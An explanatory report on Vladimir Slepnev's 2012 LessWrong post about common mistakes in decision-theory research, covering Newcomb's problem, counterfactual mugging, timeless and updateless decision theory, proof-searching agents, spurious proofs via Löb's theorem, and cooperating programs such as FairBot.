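# Cousin_it's "Common Mistakes People Make When Thinking About Decision Theory"

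## The post and the puzzles it takes for granted

"Common Mistakes People Make When Thinking About Decision Theory" is a short post about research method. Vladimir Slepnev, who writes as cousin_it, published it on 27 March 2012 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and artificial intelligence. Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational, given what the chooser believes and wants. Since 2009, a small group on the site, including Slepnev, had been trying to build new decision theories and turn them into mathematics. Other readers kept posting objections and solutions in the comments, and he thought most of these led nowhere. The post lists a handful of habits that he thought explained many of the unproductive comments. He relied on his experience of reading the threads and his memory of making the first mistake himself, not on a count of threads.

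Slepnev's interest in the field was mostly mathematical. In his undated slides, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, he asks what the correct decision is, however much reasoning it takes to find, and says he is not trying to model human decisions or build efficient AI algorithms. Many of his readers had a more practical interest and hoped the theory would one day help with Friendly AI (FAI), the site's term for advanced AI that reliably acts on good values.

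### Three mistakes, one remedy

Mistake #1 is arguing about assumptions. Slepnev writes that he lost months on two standard puzzles because he kept rejecting their premises instead of asking whether the line of inquiry was interesting on its own terms. He saw other clever people on the site making the same mistake and found the resulting conversations dull.

Mistake #2 is stopping when an idea seems good enough. Cousin_it says newcomers keep rediscovering the same few ideas and posting them in their initial excitement. He names two, appealing to uncertainty about which copy of yourself you are and adding randomness to certain formal agents, and says neither works.

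Mistake #2A is stopping when an idea really is good enough. Slepnev's example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong. Slepnev names no one else in the list because he felt his own standing on the site made it unfair to single out newcomers. In 2009 Yudkowsky sketched a formula for a new decision theory and, according to Slepnev, declared the problem solved. Slepnev thought the idea was excellent, but that writing it out in full would have led Yudkowsky to most of the results that other people later found.

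Someone making mistake #2 can't tell it apart from #2A, so both have the same remedy, which is to ask "Can I make this idea precise?" This means working out the first few implications and obvious extensions, and tracking down any conflicts with known results, before announcing the idea. Doing so turns up either the flaw or something new and formal to say. The post ends by warning that none of this will make anyone happier, since research is hard and consists largely of standing in front of a locked door feeling stupid.

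All of this takes for granted that the reader knows two puzzles and two theories.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the first puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A reliable predictor, which LessWrong writers call Omega, sets two boxes in front of you. One visibly holds $1,000. The other is closed, and Omega has put $1,000,000 in it only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000. When you choose, the closed box is already full or empty. You may take it alone (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing).

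| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. Philosophers call this a dominance argument, and such arguments can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who doesn't study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is to treat passing as fixed when studying makes it more likely. In Newcomb's problem, nothing you do now can change the contents of the box, so that mistake seems to be absent.

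Causal decision theory (CDT) turns this thought into the rule that you should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Let *p* be your probability that the closed box is full. Since your choice has no effect on the contents, *p* is the same whichever act you consider. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of *p*. A follower of CDT therefore takes both boxes, as Omega foresaw, and leaves with $1,000.

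The older rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), treats your act as evidence about the state of the world. If Omega is right 90% of the time, one-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. EDT recommends one-boxing whenever Omega's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

The usual complaint against CDT is that one-boxers end up rich. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders answer that the problem is an odd case in which someone has arranged to reward irrationality. Some grant that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, but maintain that one-boxing is still a mistake once the boxes are in place. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 31% of 1,071 academic philosophers favoured one box and 39% two, while among the 48 decision theorists the figures were 21% and 73%. On LessWrong,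 by contrast, the working assumption was that one-boxing was right, and the interesting task was to find a theory that recommended it for good reasons.

### Counterfactual mugging

EDT gets the million, but both EDT and CDT fail a second puzzle, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, which is known to be honest, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails.

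Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying is therefore the ex ante optimal policy, the plan with the highest expected payoff as judged before the problem begins. After the toss, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing at all. Someone who knew of the deal beforehand could sign a contract that penalised refusal, but Nesov rules that out, since you first hear of the game when the coin is already down. He closes off two other exits as well. The offer is unique, so you can't pay in the hope of doing better next time, and the coin lands tails in practically every branch of a quantum multiverse, so no rich twin elsewhere collects the prize.

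The one-boxer in Newcomb's problem gets a million dollars, but the person who pays here only loses money. Several of Nesov's readers said they would keep their money because the coin had already landed and the chance of winning was now zero. Those who would pay replied with the reverse case, in which Omega says that the coin favoured you but keeps the $10,000 because you would have refused to pay if it had landed the other way. You would then wish you were the kind of person who pays, they argued, and the only way to be that kind of person is to pay when the moment comes.

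One commenter objected by proposing Omega's opposite, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused to pay Omega. Let *q* be the chance that you will meet No-mega rather than Omega. A policy of paying is worth (1 − *q*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *q* × $10,000, so paying is better as long as *q* is below about 0.33. The commenter is right that the best policy beforehand depends on which predictors you thought you might meet. But the puzzle includes Omega and gives no reason to expect No-mega, so *q* is near zero and paying is still the better policy.

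The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists how the theories divide on whether to pay. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, because once the coin is known to be tails, paying neither causes a gain nor is evidence of one.

### Two theories from August 2009

A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested adding the mistake of answering "the right solution to this problem is X" when the field's goal is a general theory that gives X for this problem and the right answers for others. Yudkowsky and Wei Dai, another regular on the site, had each offered such a theory in August 2009.

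Yudkowsky's is timeless decision theory (TDT), which tells you to choose as though you were fixing the output of the computation you carry out, wherever anything runs it. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, gives the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. If you learn that the Mars display shows 56,088, you know that the Venus display does too, though no signal has passed between them. The displays are connected by a mathematical fact you were unsure of, the result of the multiplication, and Yudkowsky adds a node for that fact to the causal diagram. In Newcomb's problem, your decision and Omega's forecast of it are like the two displays. The output of your reasoning settles both, so you one-box. The added node also helps TDT avoid an error that EDT leads to. If a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking,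 while smoking itself does no harm, a follower of EDT gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though giving it up doesn't prevent cancer. A follower of TDT smokes, as a follower of CDT would.

Counterfactual mugging was harder for TDT, and the wiki lists TDT's answer as undefined. Yudkowsky said that the theory left problems open and that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of them.

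Dai's theory became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). He says he began it because there seemed little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon. A UDT agent chooses the response to each possible observation that it would have judged best before observing anything. It doesn't discard the possibilities that its evidence has excluded, so in counterfactual mugging it still counts the heads branch after the coin has come up tails. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, writes the puzzle as a short computer program that calls the agent as a subroutine. The agent starts with $100. On one side of the coin it can hand the money over, and on the other Omega adds $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have done so. With a perfect predictor, an agent that pays finishes with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses finishes with $100 either way. The difference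 is Nesov's $4,950, so the UDT agent pays.

A UDT agent still uses what it sees. In another of Dai's examples, the agent draws balls from an urn of five red and five white and must state the probability of red before each draw. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to report the share of red balls among those still in the urn, which is the same answer ordinary updating would give. Updating follows from the theory where it helps, without a separate rule requiring it.

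Dai later summarized what the new theories have in common, in a comment on an introduction to decision theory by the LessWrong writer orthonormal. He wrote that you decide the logical fact that the program which is you has a certain output, and that the consequences of the decision are the logical consequences of that fact. His original post didn't explain how the agent would work out what follows from each possible output. It left that to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which Dai didn't know how to build. Slepnev and others tried using a search for formal proofs instead.

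### March 2012

That work was very active when Slepnev wrote his list. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists among the month's posts a piece by Nesov on predicting decisions (9 March), one by Dai on bargaining under uncertainty about mathematics (21 March) and the first part of a semi-formal comparison of decision theories by orthonormal (24 March). The introduction on which Dai commented, orthonormal's *Decision Theories* (2012), came out on 13 March. orthonormal wrote it for readers who wondered why people on the site kept going on about the subject, and named Slepnev among the developers of the newer theories. One reader asked in reply what such artificial situations had to do with real people's decisions, the sort of comment that Slepnev would put under #1 two weeks later.

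Two days before the post, cousin_it (2012) showed in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* how a valid proof could lead a UDT-style agent to a bad choice. In the comments, a reader suggested adding a little randomness to fix this, which is one of the two ideas the list gives under #2.

The list drew a moderate response. In a May 2025 copy of the GreaterWrong index, it had 67 points and 27 comments, ranking eleventh by points among the posts from that March. The introductory post had 111 points and 174 comments, and the post on spurious proofs had 33 points and 43 comments.

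Slepnev lists #2 before #2A, but this report covers #2A first, after the dispute over assumptions, because that order follows the mathematics. Adding randomness is a repair to a proof-searching agent, and that agent came out of efforts to make Yudkowsky's 2009 formula exact.

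## Arguing about a puzzle's assumptions

*Formalizing Newcomb's* (cousin_it, 2009), which Slepnev wrote three years before his list, is a good example of mistake #1. In it, he tried to settle the problem by asking how Omega makes its predictions. Omega might see your choice through a time loop or simulate you, and in either case he thought you should one-box. It might instead scan your brain and calculate the answer without simulating you. But then you could build the same scanner, learn the prediction and do the opposite, so he decided this kind of predictor was impossible. Finally, Omega might be something like God, which nobody could copy, and he saw no mathematics to do in that case.

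In the comments, Slepnev admitted he had wanted to show the problem's "craziness and irrelevance" because he was sick of people citing it as important. Yudkowsky offered cases where it might matter, including AIs that know each other's source code. He also pointed out that Omega only has to predict people, which is much easier than predicting every possible program. Another commenter said a scanner that was right 99.9999999% of the time would do as well as a perfect one. orthonormal called the post a creative way to avoid considering the problem, and amended the puzzle so that Omega makes no offer to anyone whose plan would produce a contradiction. orthonormal also said the question was worth confronting on its own terms. In 2012 Slepnev described what he should have asked himself in almost the same words.

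### Slepnev's argument

Cousin_it argues against disputing a puzzle's assumptions, partly because he lost months to such disputes. He says nobody can really judge an assumption before exploring its implications in detail. He points out that people once dismissed electromagnetism as an impractical toy, and thought number theory hopelessly abstract until cryptography came along. He thinks people make progress by following interesting assumptions wherever they lead, and that comments calling his assumptions unintuitive, unphysical or irrelevant to FAI hinder this.

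The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because Slepnev picked two fields that succeeded. To know how often strange assumptions prove useful, you would also have to count the ones that didn't, and he doesn't mention any. Two successes do refute the claim that research which looks useless always stays useless, but they don't show how likely Newcomb's problem is to be worth your time. They also address only one of the three complaints. People who dismissed number theory doubted that it was useful, not that it was true, whereas someone who calls Omega unphysical doubts that the premises could ever hold.

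The claim that nobody can judge in advance also creates a problem for Slepnev's own advice to explore *interesting* assumptions. There are far too many assumptions to explore them all, so people have to choose some before they know the results.

The lost months may not have been a complete waste. The 2009 post drew 117 comments, and one reader called it the most valuable discussion of Newcomb's problem the site had had. By 2012 Slepnev was writing the puzzle as a world program, much as Dai had done with counterfactual mugging. The program returns a utility and calls the agent twice, once to decide what goes in the closed box and once for the actual choice. This closely resembles the simulating Omega in his 2009 post.

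### The assumption that TDT rejected

The most serious objection in the comments was that TDT itself began as an argument about an assumption. It almost certainly came from Wei Dai, because the commenter mentions answering a 2002 email from Hal Finney, and that email is a reply to Dai.

The assumption belongs to game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only his own. Dai argued that this essentially treats the players' decisions as independent:

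P(B = b | A = a) = P(B = b | A ≠ a)

Here A and B are the two players' actions, and the equation means that learning one player's action tells you nothing about the other's. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* gives the same diagnosis and develops an equilibrium concept without the assumption. Dai credits Yudkowsky with realising that the opposite assumption could be more relevant, especially for AIs. Dai asked how Yudkowsky could have passed this on to anyone without arguing about assumptions.

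A prisoner's dilemma shows how much depends on it. Each player cooperates or defects, and the first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose first that the choices are independent and B cooperates with probability *q*. Cooperating is worth 5*q* to A. Defecting is worth 6*q* + (1 − *q*) = 5*q* + 1, which is 1 more whatever *q* is. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each.

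Now suppose both players are copies of one deterministic program with the same input. They must make the same choice, so neither can get 6 or 0. Each copy gets 5 if the program cooperates and 1 if it defects.

The copies don't have to be perfect. If B matches A's choice with probability *r* whether A cooperates or defects, then cooperating is worth 5*r* and defecting is worth 6(1 − *r*) + *r* = 6 − 5*r*. Cooperating is worth more when *r* is above 0.6. A follower of CDT could accept these probabilities and still defect, since A's choice doesn't cause B's. TDT avoids this by treating the matching outputs as one decision, as it does in Newcomb's problem.

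Dai had once been on the other side of this dispute. Dai (2002), in *SSA and game theory*, imagined two prisoners with amnesia who don't know which prisoner they are. Both get five years if both defect and one year if both cooperate. If only one defects, he gets three months and the other gets ten years. Dai reasoned that if you expect the other prisoner to cooperate, you do better by defecting, so cooperation is not an equilibrium.

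Finney (2002) answered two days later in *Re*. He supposed that the prisoners were duplicates running the same deterministic program, down to the state of their random number generators. The other player could then no more act differently than an image in a mirror could. Only two of the four outcomes were possible, and mutual cooperation was the better one. Dai says that he wrote back to agree, that neither of them followed it up, and that he had forgotten the exchange until the day before he commented on Slepnev's post.

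That history supports both Dai and Slepnev. Finney reached something close to TDT's central idea by disputing an assumption, as Dai's objection would suggest. But nobody worked out its implications, and it went unused for years, which is the kind of waste Slepnev was complaining about.

Slepnev replied that some of the credit belonged to Douglas Hofstadter, who had argued earlier that similar reasoners should cooperate. He thought people listened to Yudkowsky because Yudkowsky said he had a mathematical analysis, not merely a feeling that game theory's assumptions were wrong. He conceded that anyone who explores their alternative assumptions and finds interesting implications is exempt from mistake #1.

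Dai remembered his own conversion differently. Hofstadter had been talking about people, who may not make decisions in similar enough ways for the argument to work. Yudkowsky's fallback, that the argument would at least apply to AIs that knew each other's source code, convinced Dai. The mathematics alone wouldn't have interested him much. Arguing about whether the assumption was realistic therefore helped Dai in a way that Slepnev thought such arguments never did.

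Researchers have since studied the alternative assumption extensively. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. They credit Moshe Tennenholtz with a 2004 theorem, five years before TDT, on what such programs can achieve in equilibrium. His equilibria were very brittle, so Cooper and colleagues look at programs that run their opponents instead of reading them. These programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave the same way.

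A commenter suggested adding the exemption to the post, but the published text doesn't include it. It would have changed the advice a good deal by allowing people to dispute a premise as long as they went on to work out the alternative. The rule would still be awkward to follow, because you can't know whether the implications are interesting until you have worked them out.

Without the exemption, the label made it easy to dismiss people. In the discussion of cousin_it's post on spurious proofs, a critic argued that any agent in our universe must have slight randomness in its output. Someone replied that this looked like "arguing about assumptions", and that unless it led to new mathematics there was no sense in exploring it, "even if it's true". Its writer later withdrew that reply, which is now anonymous. cousin_it treated the critic better, explaining the technical difficulty he saw and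 saying it would be cool if the critic found a way round it.

Another reader thought the authors were partly to blame. He had been unsure what Slepnev's recent technical posts assumed, and suggested that people would argue less about assumptions if posts stated them openly and linked to background reading. Slepnev invited his questions and answered them at length. He said readers can usually assume that the agent's proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. He also admitted that nobody had a rigorous general definition of "maximizing" the output of a program that takes no input, so a newcomer had good reason to find the set-up puzzling. The output of such a program is a constant, and an agent can try to maximize it only because it doesn't yet know what the constant is.

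Dai had a different worry about the months Slepnev lost. He thought cleverer people might both argue less about assumptions and get more interesting results, in which case arguing less wouldn't help anyone else. Slepnev agreed that intelligence played a part, but said he saw the same pattern when he compared himself at different times. That comparison rules out differences in talent between people but not the effect of practice, since he also knew much more about the subject by 2012.

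### Interesting to whom?

Dai also questioned the idea of taking a puzzle on its own terms. He worked on Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging because he saw them as simplified versions of real problems in ethics and FAI design. He asked why Slepnev found these puzzles interesting, out of the countless others he could have chosen, and suggested that Slepnev might have been drawn to them, without realizing it, because they were important.

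Slepnev thought it was more likely tracking reputation gained per unit of effort. Academic mathematics was crowded, and his mathematician friends got no feedback on their papers. Decision theory on LessWrong was frustratingly informal and full of people who wanted it made formal, so his posts found readers. He didn't think he would still be doing this if one of his early posts on the prisoner's dilemma had been received coldly. He added that it hadn't felt so cynical from the inside.

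The reply was that Slepnev had handed the judgement over to the LessWrong community and the Singularity Institute, the research group Yudkowsky had co-founded, and that they judged mostly by relevance to FAI. He accepted this, though he said it didn't make FAI his own motive, any more than enjoying sex makes someone care about genetic fitness. But it does explain how he could ignore relevance, since other people had already argued about which problems mattered and he could work on the ones they rewarded.

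Someone then objected that Slepnev's advice suits only some goals, because people who care about FAI, or about anything besides the community's approval, have to think and argue about assumptions, though they can overdo it. Slepnev was also asked, half in jest, whether he would change his ultimate goals for a large enough reward. He wondered how that would change his behaviour, since he knew of no other viable mathematical approach to FAI.

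The commenter who had proposed adding "the right solution to this problem is X" to the list suggested two more mistakes. One is taking speculative ideas too seriously and applying them to real life before anyone has worked out the details. The other is doing decision theory at all, if your aim is a good outcome from advanced AI and not the theory itself or the fun of solving puzzles. He exempted himself because his interest was philosophical, and he exempted Slepnev too. Will Newsome, another reader, wondered whether studying the foundations of decision theory might be a moral duty, because ethics and the theory of knowledge seem to depend on them.

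### Three philosophical challenges

Academic writers have disputed the puzzles more carefully than the commenters who annoyed Slepnev. The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, warns against "fantastic assumptions", where someone accepts something wildly unlike reality because it might be true, then keeps reasoning from facts about the reality they have just given up.

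His clearest example is John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person follows a program's rules by hand and produces good Chinese without understanding a word. In one version the person memorises the whole program. Defenders of the argument scoff at the idea that a second mind, one that understands Chinese, could then exist in the same head, and point out that psychiatry has no record of this. Neal replies that the person would need at least a billion times the speed and memory of an ordinary human, so psychiatric records are not evidence about someone like that.

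Neal thinks the fantastic part of Newcomb's problem is the accuracy of the predictions. Omega would have to measure your brain and simulate it with technology far beyond ours, and quantum effects might make this impossible even in principle. Neal still asks what else would be true if Omega could do it, and concludes that you might be the simulation and should one-box. He explores the premise more thoroughly than someone who simply grants that Omega is reliable.

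The philosopher Peter Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, goes further and denies that there is a right choice. He builds on the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, who eventually compared Newcomb problems to Escher's staircase, where you climb without a break and end up where you started. Slezak tries to pinpoint the loop with two statements: "I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts" and "The demon predicts whatever I choose." Together they imply that I choose the opposite of whatever I choose, which has the same structure as the Liar paradox ("This sentence is false").

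The first statement isn't part of Newcomb's problem. The player doesn't know the prediction and has no need to defy it. Someone who always one-boxes or always two-boxes is easy to predict without contradiction. Finney's email describes a predictor that would work, in which an experimenter runs a deterministic program until it chooses, rewinds it, fills the boxes to match and runs it again. The contradiction arises only when the player can find out the prediction and do the opposite, as with the copied scanner in cousin_it's 2009 post, and orthonormal's amendment removes that case.

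Slezak also objects to giving the predictor a plausible mechanism, because he thinks the puzzle can't fit any causal structure. Yet he ends by proposing a laboratory version. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding, and a computer could use that time to put the million in the box or leave it empty. This version has an ordinary causal structure, since the early brain activity leads to both the decision and the contents of the box.

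In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts the stories but disputes how LessWrong scores them. He had refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on functional decision theory (FDT), a successor to TDT. The paper argued that FDT is better because agents who follow it end up with more. Schwarz replies that whether FDT does better depends on how you measure success.

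Suppose a single $1 payment to a blackmailer would save you from ruin. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane because you can no longer avoid being blackmailed. Among people who face the demand, those who pay do far better, though those who refuse may do better over a whole lifetime because they face fewer demands.

Even the lifetime comparison depends on the numbers. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, and the blackmailer always targets people who would pay. A policy of paying then costs $1, and a policy of refusing costs $100,000 times the chance that the blackmailer targets you by mistake. Refusing is therefore cheaper only if that chance is below 1 in 100,000.

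Schwarz also thinks you could get many of FDT's advantages by changing what a CDT agent wants. An agent proud enough to prefer being exposed over paying will refuse blackmail, and one that cares about its twin as much as itself will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises. Slepnev's advice to explore the implications doesn't help much here, because both sides can agree on what every agent gets in every case and still disagree about which outcomes should count.

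## The formula Yudkowsky left informal and the agents built from it

Slepnev's example of mistake #2A, stopping when an idea really is good enough, is one line of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky wrote that "formally you'd use a Godelian diagonal" to state his rule, and then gave the rule. In slightly tidier notation, the agent picks the action A with the highest value of

Σ Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

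where the sum runs over every possible outcome O. You multiply how good each outcome is by the probability that it would come about if "this computation" produced A, and add up the results. The arrow means "if this were so, that would follow". To evaluate it, Yudkowsky takes the causal diagram, sets the node for the computation's output to A by hand, and sees what changes downstream. A follower of CDT would use a similar sum, but would imagine changing the physical act instead.

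The words "this computation" refer to the formula itself. A program that tries to find its own output by running itself would call itself forever, and the Gödelian diagonal avoids this. Kurt Gödel showed how a sentence of arithmetic can refer to itself through a code number. Programmers use a similar trick, quining, to write programs that contain their own source code. An agent built this way can suppose that its output is A without first computing it.

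Self-reference lets the agent identify which computation to think about, but not work out what would follow if that computation produced A. A deterministic program has only one output, so supposing any other output means supposing something mathematically false. Yudkowsky relied on the causal diagram to handle this, and admitted he couldn't yet say how to draw it in general. The hard cases included computations that depend on other computations, or that reason about them without simulating them. Slepnev thought anyone who wrote out the diagonal would immediately have to ask what the resulting agent does and how to prove it.

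### The agent of August 2010

Cousin_it (2010) replaced the causal diagram with a search for proofs in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. He claimed credit only for the specific formalization, and said it built on Nesov's idea of "ambient control", which built on Dai's UDT, which built on Yudkowsky's TDT.

The agent faces a world program like the one described earlier for Newcomb's problem. With action 1 for one-boxing and action 2 for two-boxing, it amounts to this:

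```
def world():
    closed_box = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    open_box   = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return closed_box + open_box
```

The agent can read this program's source code as well as its own. It searches all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U", then returns the A from the theorem with the largest U. Here it easily proves that action 1 implies 1,000,000 and that action 2 implies 1,000, so it one-boxes.

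It is less obvious why the agent can trust these theorems. In logic, "if P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. The agent never returns 2, so "agent()==2 implies world()==U" is true for every U, including a billion. If the agent could prove the version with a billion, it would take both boxes.

A commenter explained why this doesn't happen. Suppose the agent returns *x* and the other action is *y*. The theorem the agent acts on has the premise "agent()==*x*", which is true because the agent returns *x*. So if arithmetic is consistent, the agent can prove only the correct utility for *x*. Now suppose it could prove two different utilities for *y*. Then it could prove that returning *y* leads to a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that *y* leads to a higher utility than *x*, so the agent would have returned *y*, contrary to what we supposed. Each action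 therefore has just one provable utility, assuming the search is long enough to find the proofs involved.

The agent can't use this argument to prove that it won't take both boxes, because the argument depends on arithmetic being consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. If the agent could prove that it won't take both boxes, the nonsense theorems would return.

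The result is a deterministic program that has full access to its own code and still compares what it "could" do. Slepnev called it completely impractical. A reader asked what it added to the simpler method of replacing each call to the agent with a constant and picking the best constant. The answer was "Admittedly, not much," though this agent would also detect a differently written program in the world that provably returned the same value. This lets it handle Yudkowsky's two calculators without anyone drawing the node that connects them. The method covers only what the agent supposes about itself, and Slepnev warned that it would fail miserably if one agent used it to reason about another.

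### Taking $5 instead of $10

The 2010 agent avoids nonsense by finishing its search and picking the highest utility it finds, but an agent that accepts the first valid argument it finds lacks this protection. Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT, and Nesov and orthonormal asked for a formal example. Cousin_it gave one in March 2012.

In it, action 1 pays 5 and action 2 pays 10. A separate program, Q, gives the agent a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action, and otherwise it works the problem out for itself. Q is malicious, and searches only for a proof of this statement, X:

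"If the agent takes action 1, the utility is 5, and if it doesn't, the utility is at most 5."

X looks false, since action 2 pays 10. But Löb's theorem makes it provable:

1. Suppose X has a proof. Q searches all proofs in order, so it finds one and hands it to the agent.
2. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid and takes action 1.
3. The utility is then 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because its premise is false.
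4. So if X is provable, X is true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, and it therefore proves "if X is provable, then X".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves X.

Q therefore finds its proof, and the agent takes 5 when it could have had 10. The system's proof of X is correct, but X is true only because the agent believed it.

Nesov explained that Q differs from an ordinary proof searcher only in rejecting natural proofs, and that this "motivated skepticism" is enough to make the spurious proof come true. Slepnev thought the same thing could happen even if the agent wasn't designed to reject natural proofs. Suppose the program has to do a long calculation before it returns the 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best then becomes much longer because it has to cover the calculation, but the spurious proof can ignore it. An agent that starts with the actions likely to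 have short proofs may then find the spurious one first. If the long calculation returned 0 instead of 10, the agent might even make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

orthonormal asked whether someone could write a world that fools an agent with no Q, one that searches for proofs by length and acts on the first. Slepnev didn't know. A commenter called gRR made several attempts, and Slepnev kept finding steps that didn't follow. He eventually told gRR that the proof lacked a "compelling internal idea", so rearranging the symbols probably wouldn't save it. The exchange shows both sides of Slepnev's remedy. Asking for precision exposed the gaps, but it didn't provide the missing idea.

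### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov had already found a fix for some agents of this kind. Before considering consequences, the agent checks for each action whether it can prove that it won't take that action. If it finds a proof, it takes the action immediately. People call this "playing chicken with the universe".

The agent never has to carry out the threat. If arithmetic proved that the agent won't take action 2, the agent would take it, making the proved statement false. So no such proof exists, as long as arithmetic proves only truths. The agent therefore can't prove "if I take action 2, I get 0" by first proving that it won't take action 2.

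Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, studied when an agent needs this repair. His agent has an oracle that tells it whether a statement is provable. For each action, the agent tries possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove, then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. Suppose it tries 5 first for the $5 action and 0 first for the $10 action. If arithmetic proved that the agent won't take the $10, it would also prove "if I take the $10, I get 0". The agent would then record 0 for the $10 action and 5 for the $5 action, and take the $5. So if it is provable that the agent won't take the $10, the agent won't take it. By Löb's theorem, it is provable, and the agent takes the $5 even with no malicious program involved.

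He proved that only one kind of search order guarantees the best choice when the agent knows only the possible actions and utilities. The agent must try the highest possible utility first for every action. A proof that it won't take an action then makes that action appear to have the highest possible utility. This serves the same purpose as Nesov's clause, and keeping the largest utility it finds protects the 2010 agent in a similar way.

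Benson-Tilsen wasn't satisfied with playing chicken, because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. He didn't know whether an agent able to rewrite its own code would keep the playing-chicken clause. The clause is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. A probabilistic version could have the agent take any action to which it assigns probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal.

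Work on modal UDT, a version of the agent written in provability logic, uncovered a worse problem. This agent considers outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome under consideration. That amounts to playing chicken without a separate clause. In the problem case, action 2 always gives a middling outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless arithmetic proves that the agent won't take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. Modal UDT takes action 2, although action 1 seems clearly better. If the agent really took action 1, there could be no such proof, so it would get the best outcome.

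The reason is again Löb's theorem. Let K be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, it is provable that it doesn't". Suppose K is provable. Then it is provable that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. But the agent takes action 1 only if it has a proof that action 1 leads to the best or the middling outcome. So if it takes action 1, the two proofs together show that it doesn't, which is what K says. K is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent concludes that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. In effect, it judges action 1 by what would happen if it took the action as a move in the game of chicken. An agent with a stronger proof system avoids this problem, but you can build a similar example for it.

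*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats these failures as cases of a general problem, "spurious counterfactuals". Uncertainty often doesn't prevent them, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between $5 and $10 can make the same mistake within that 95%. The failures arise because the diagonal didn't settle what it means, in Yudkowsky's formula, to suppose that a fixed program does something it doesn't do.

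### Programs that cooperate

Löb's theorem also led to a positive result in the prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. The simplest program that cooperates safely in this game is CliqueBot, which cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. It therefore defects even against a copy of itself that has one extra comment in the code.

LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, studied FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as arithmetic proves only truths. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. If there is a proof that both cooperate, both find it and cooperate. This implication is provable from their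 code, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. Slepnev proved this result in an unpublished draft of 2012, and LaVictoire and colleagues printed his proof with his permission. Unlike CliqueBots, two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

The two programs here make a useful proof true by believing it, just as the agent in the $5 example does with a spurious one.

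FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator. It must look for this second proof in a stronger system that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that assumption, it couldn't prove that FairBot will find no proof that the defector cooperates. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), a longer paper by the same group, describes the exchange of source code as analogous to Newcomb's problem.

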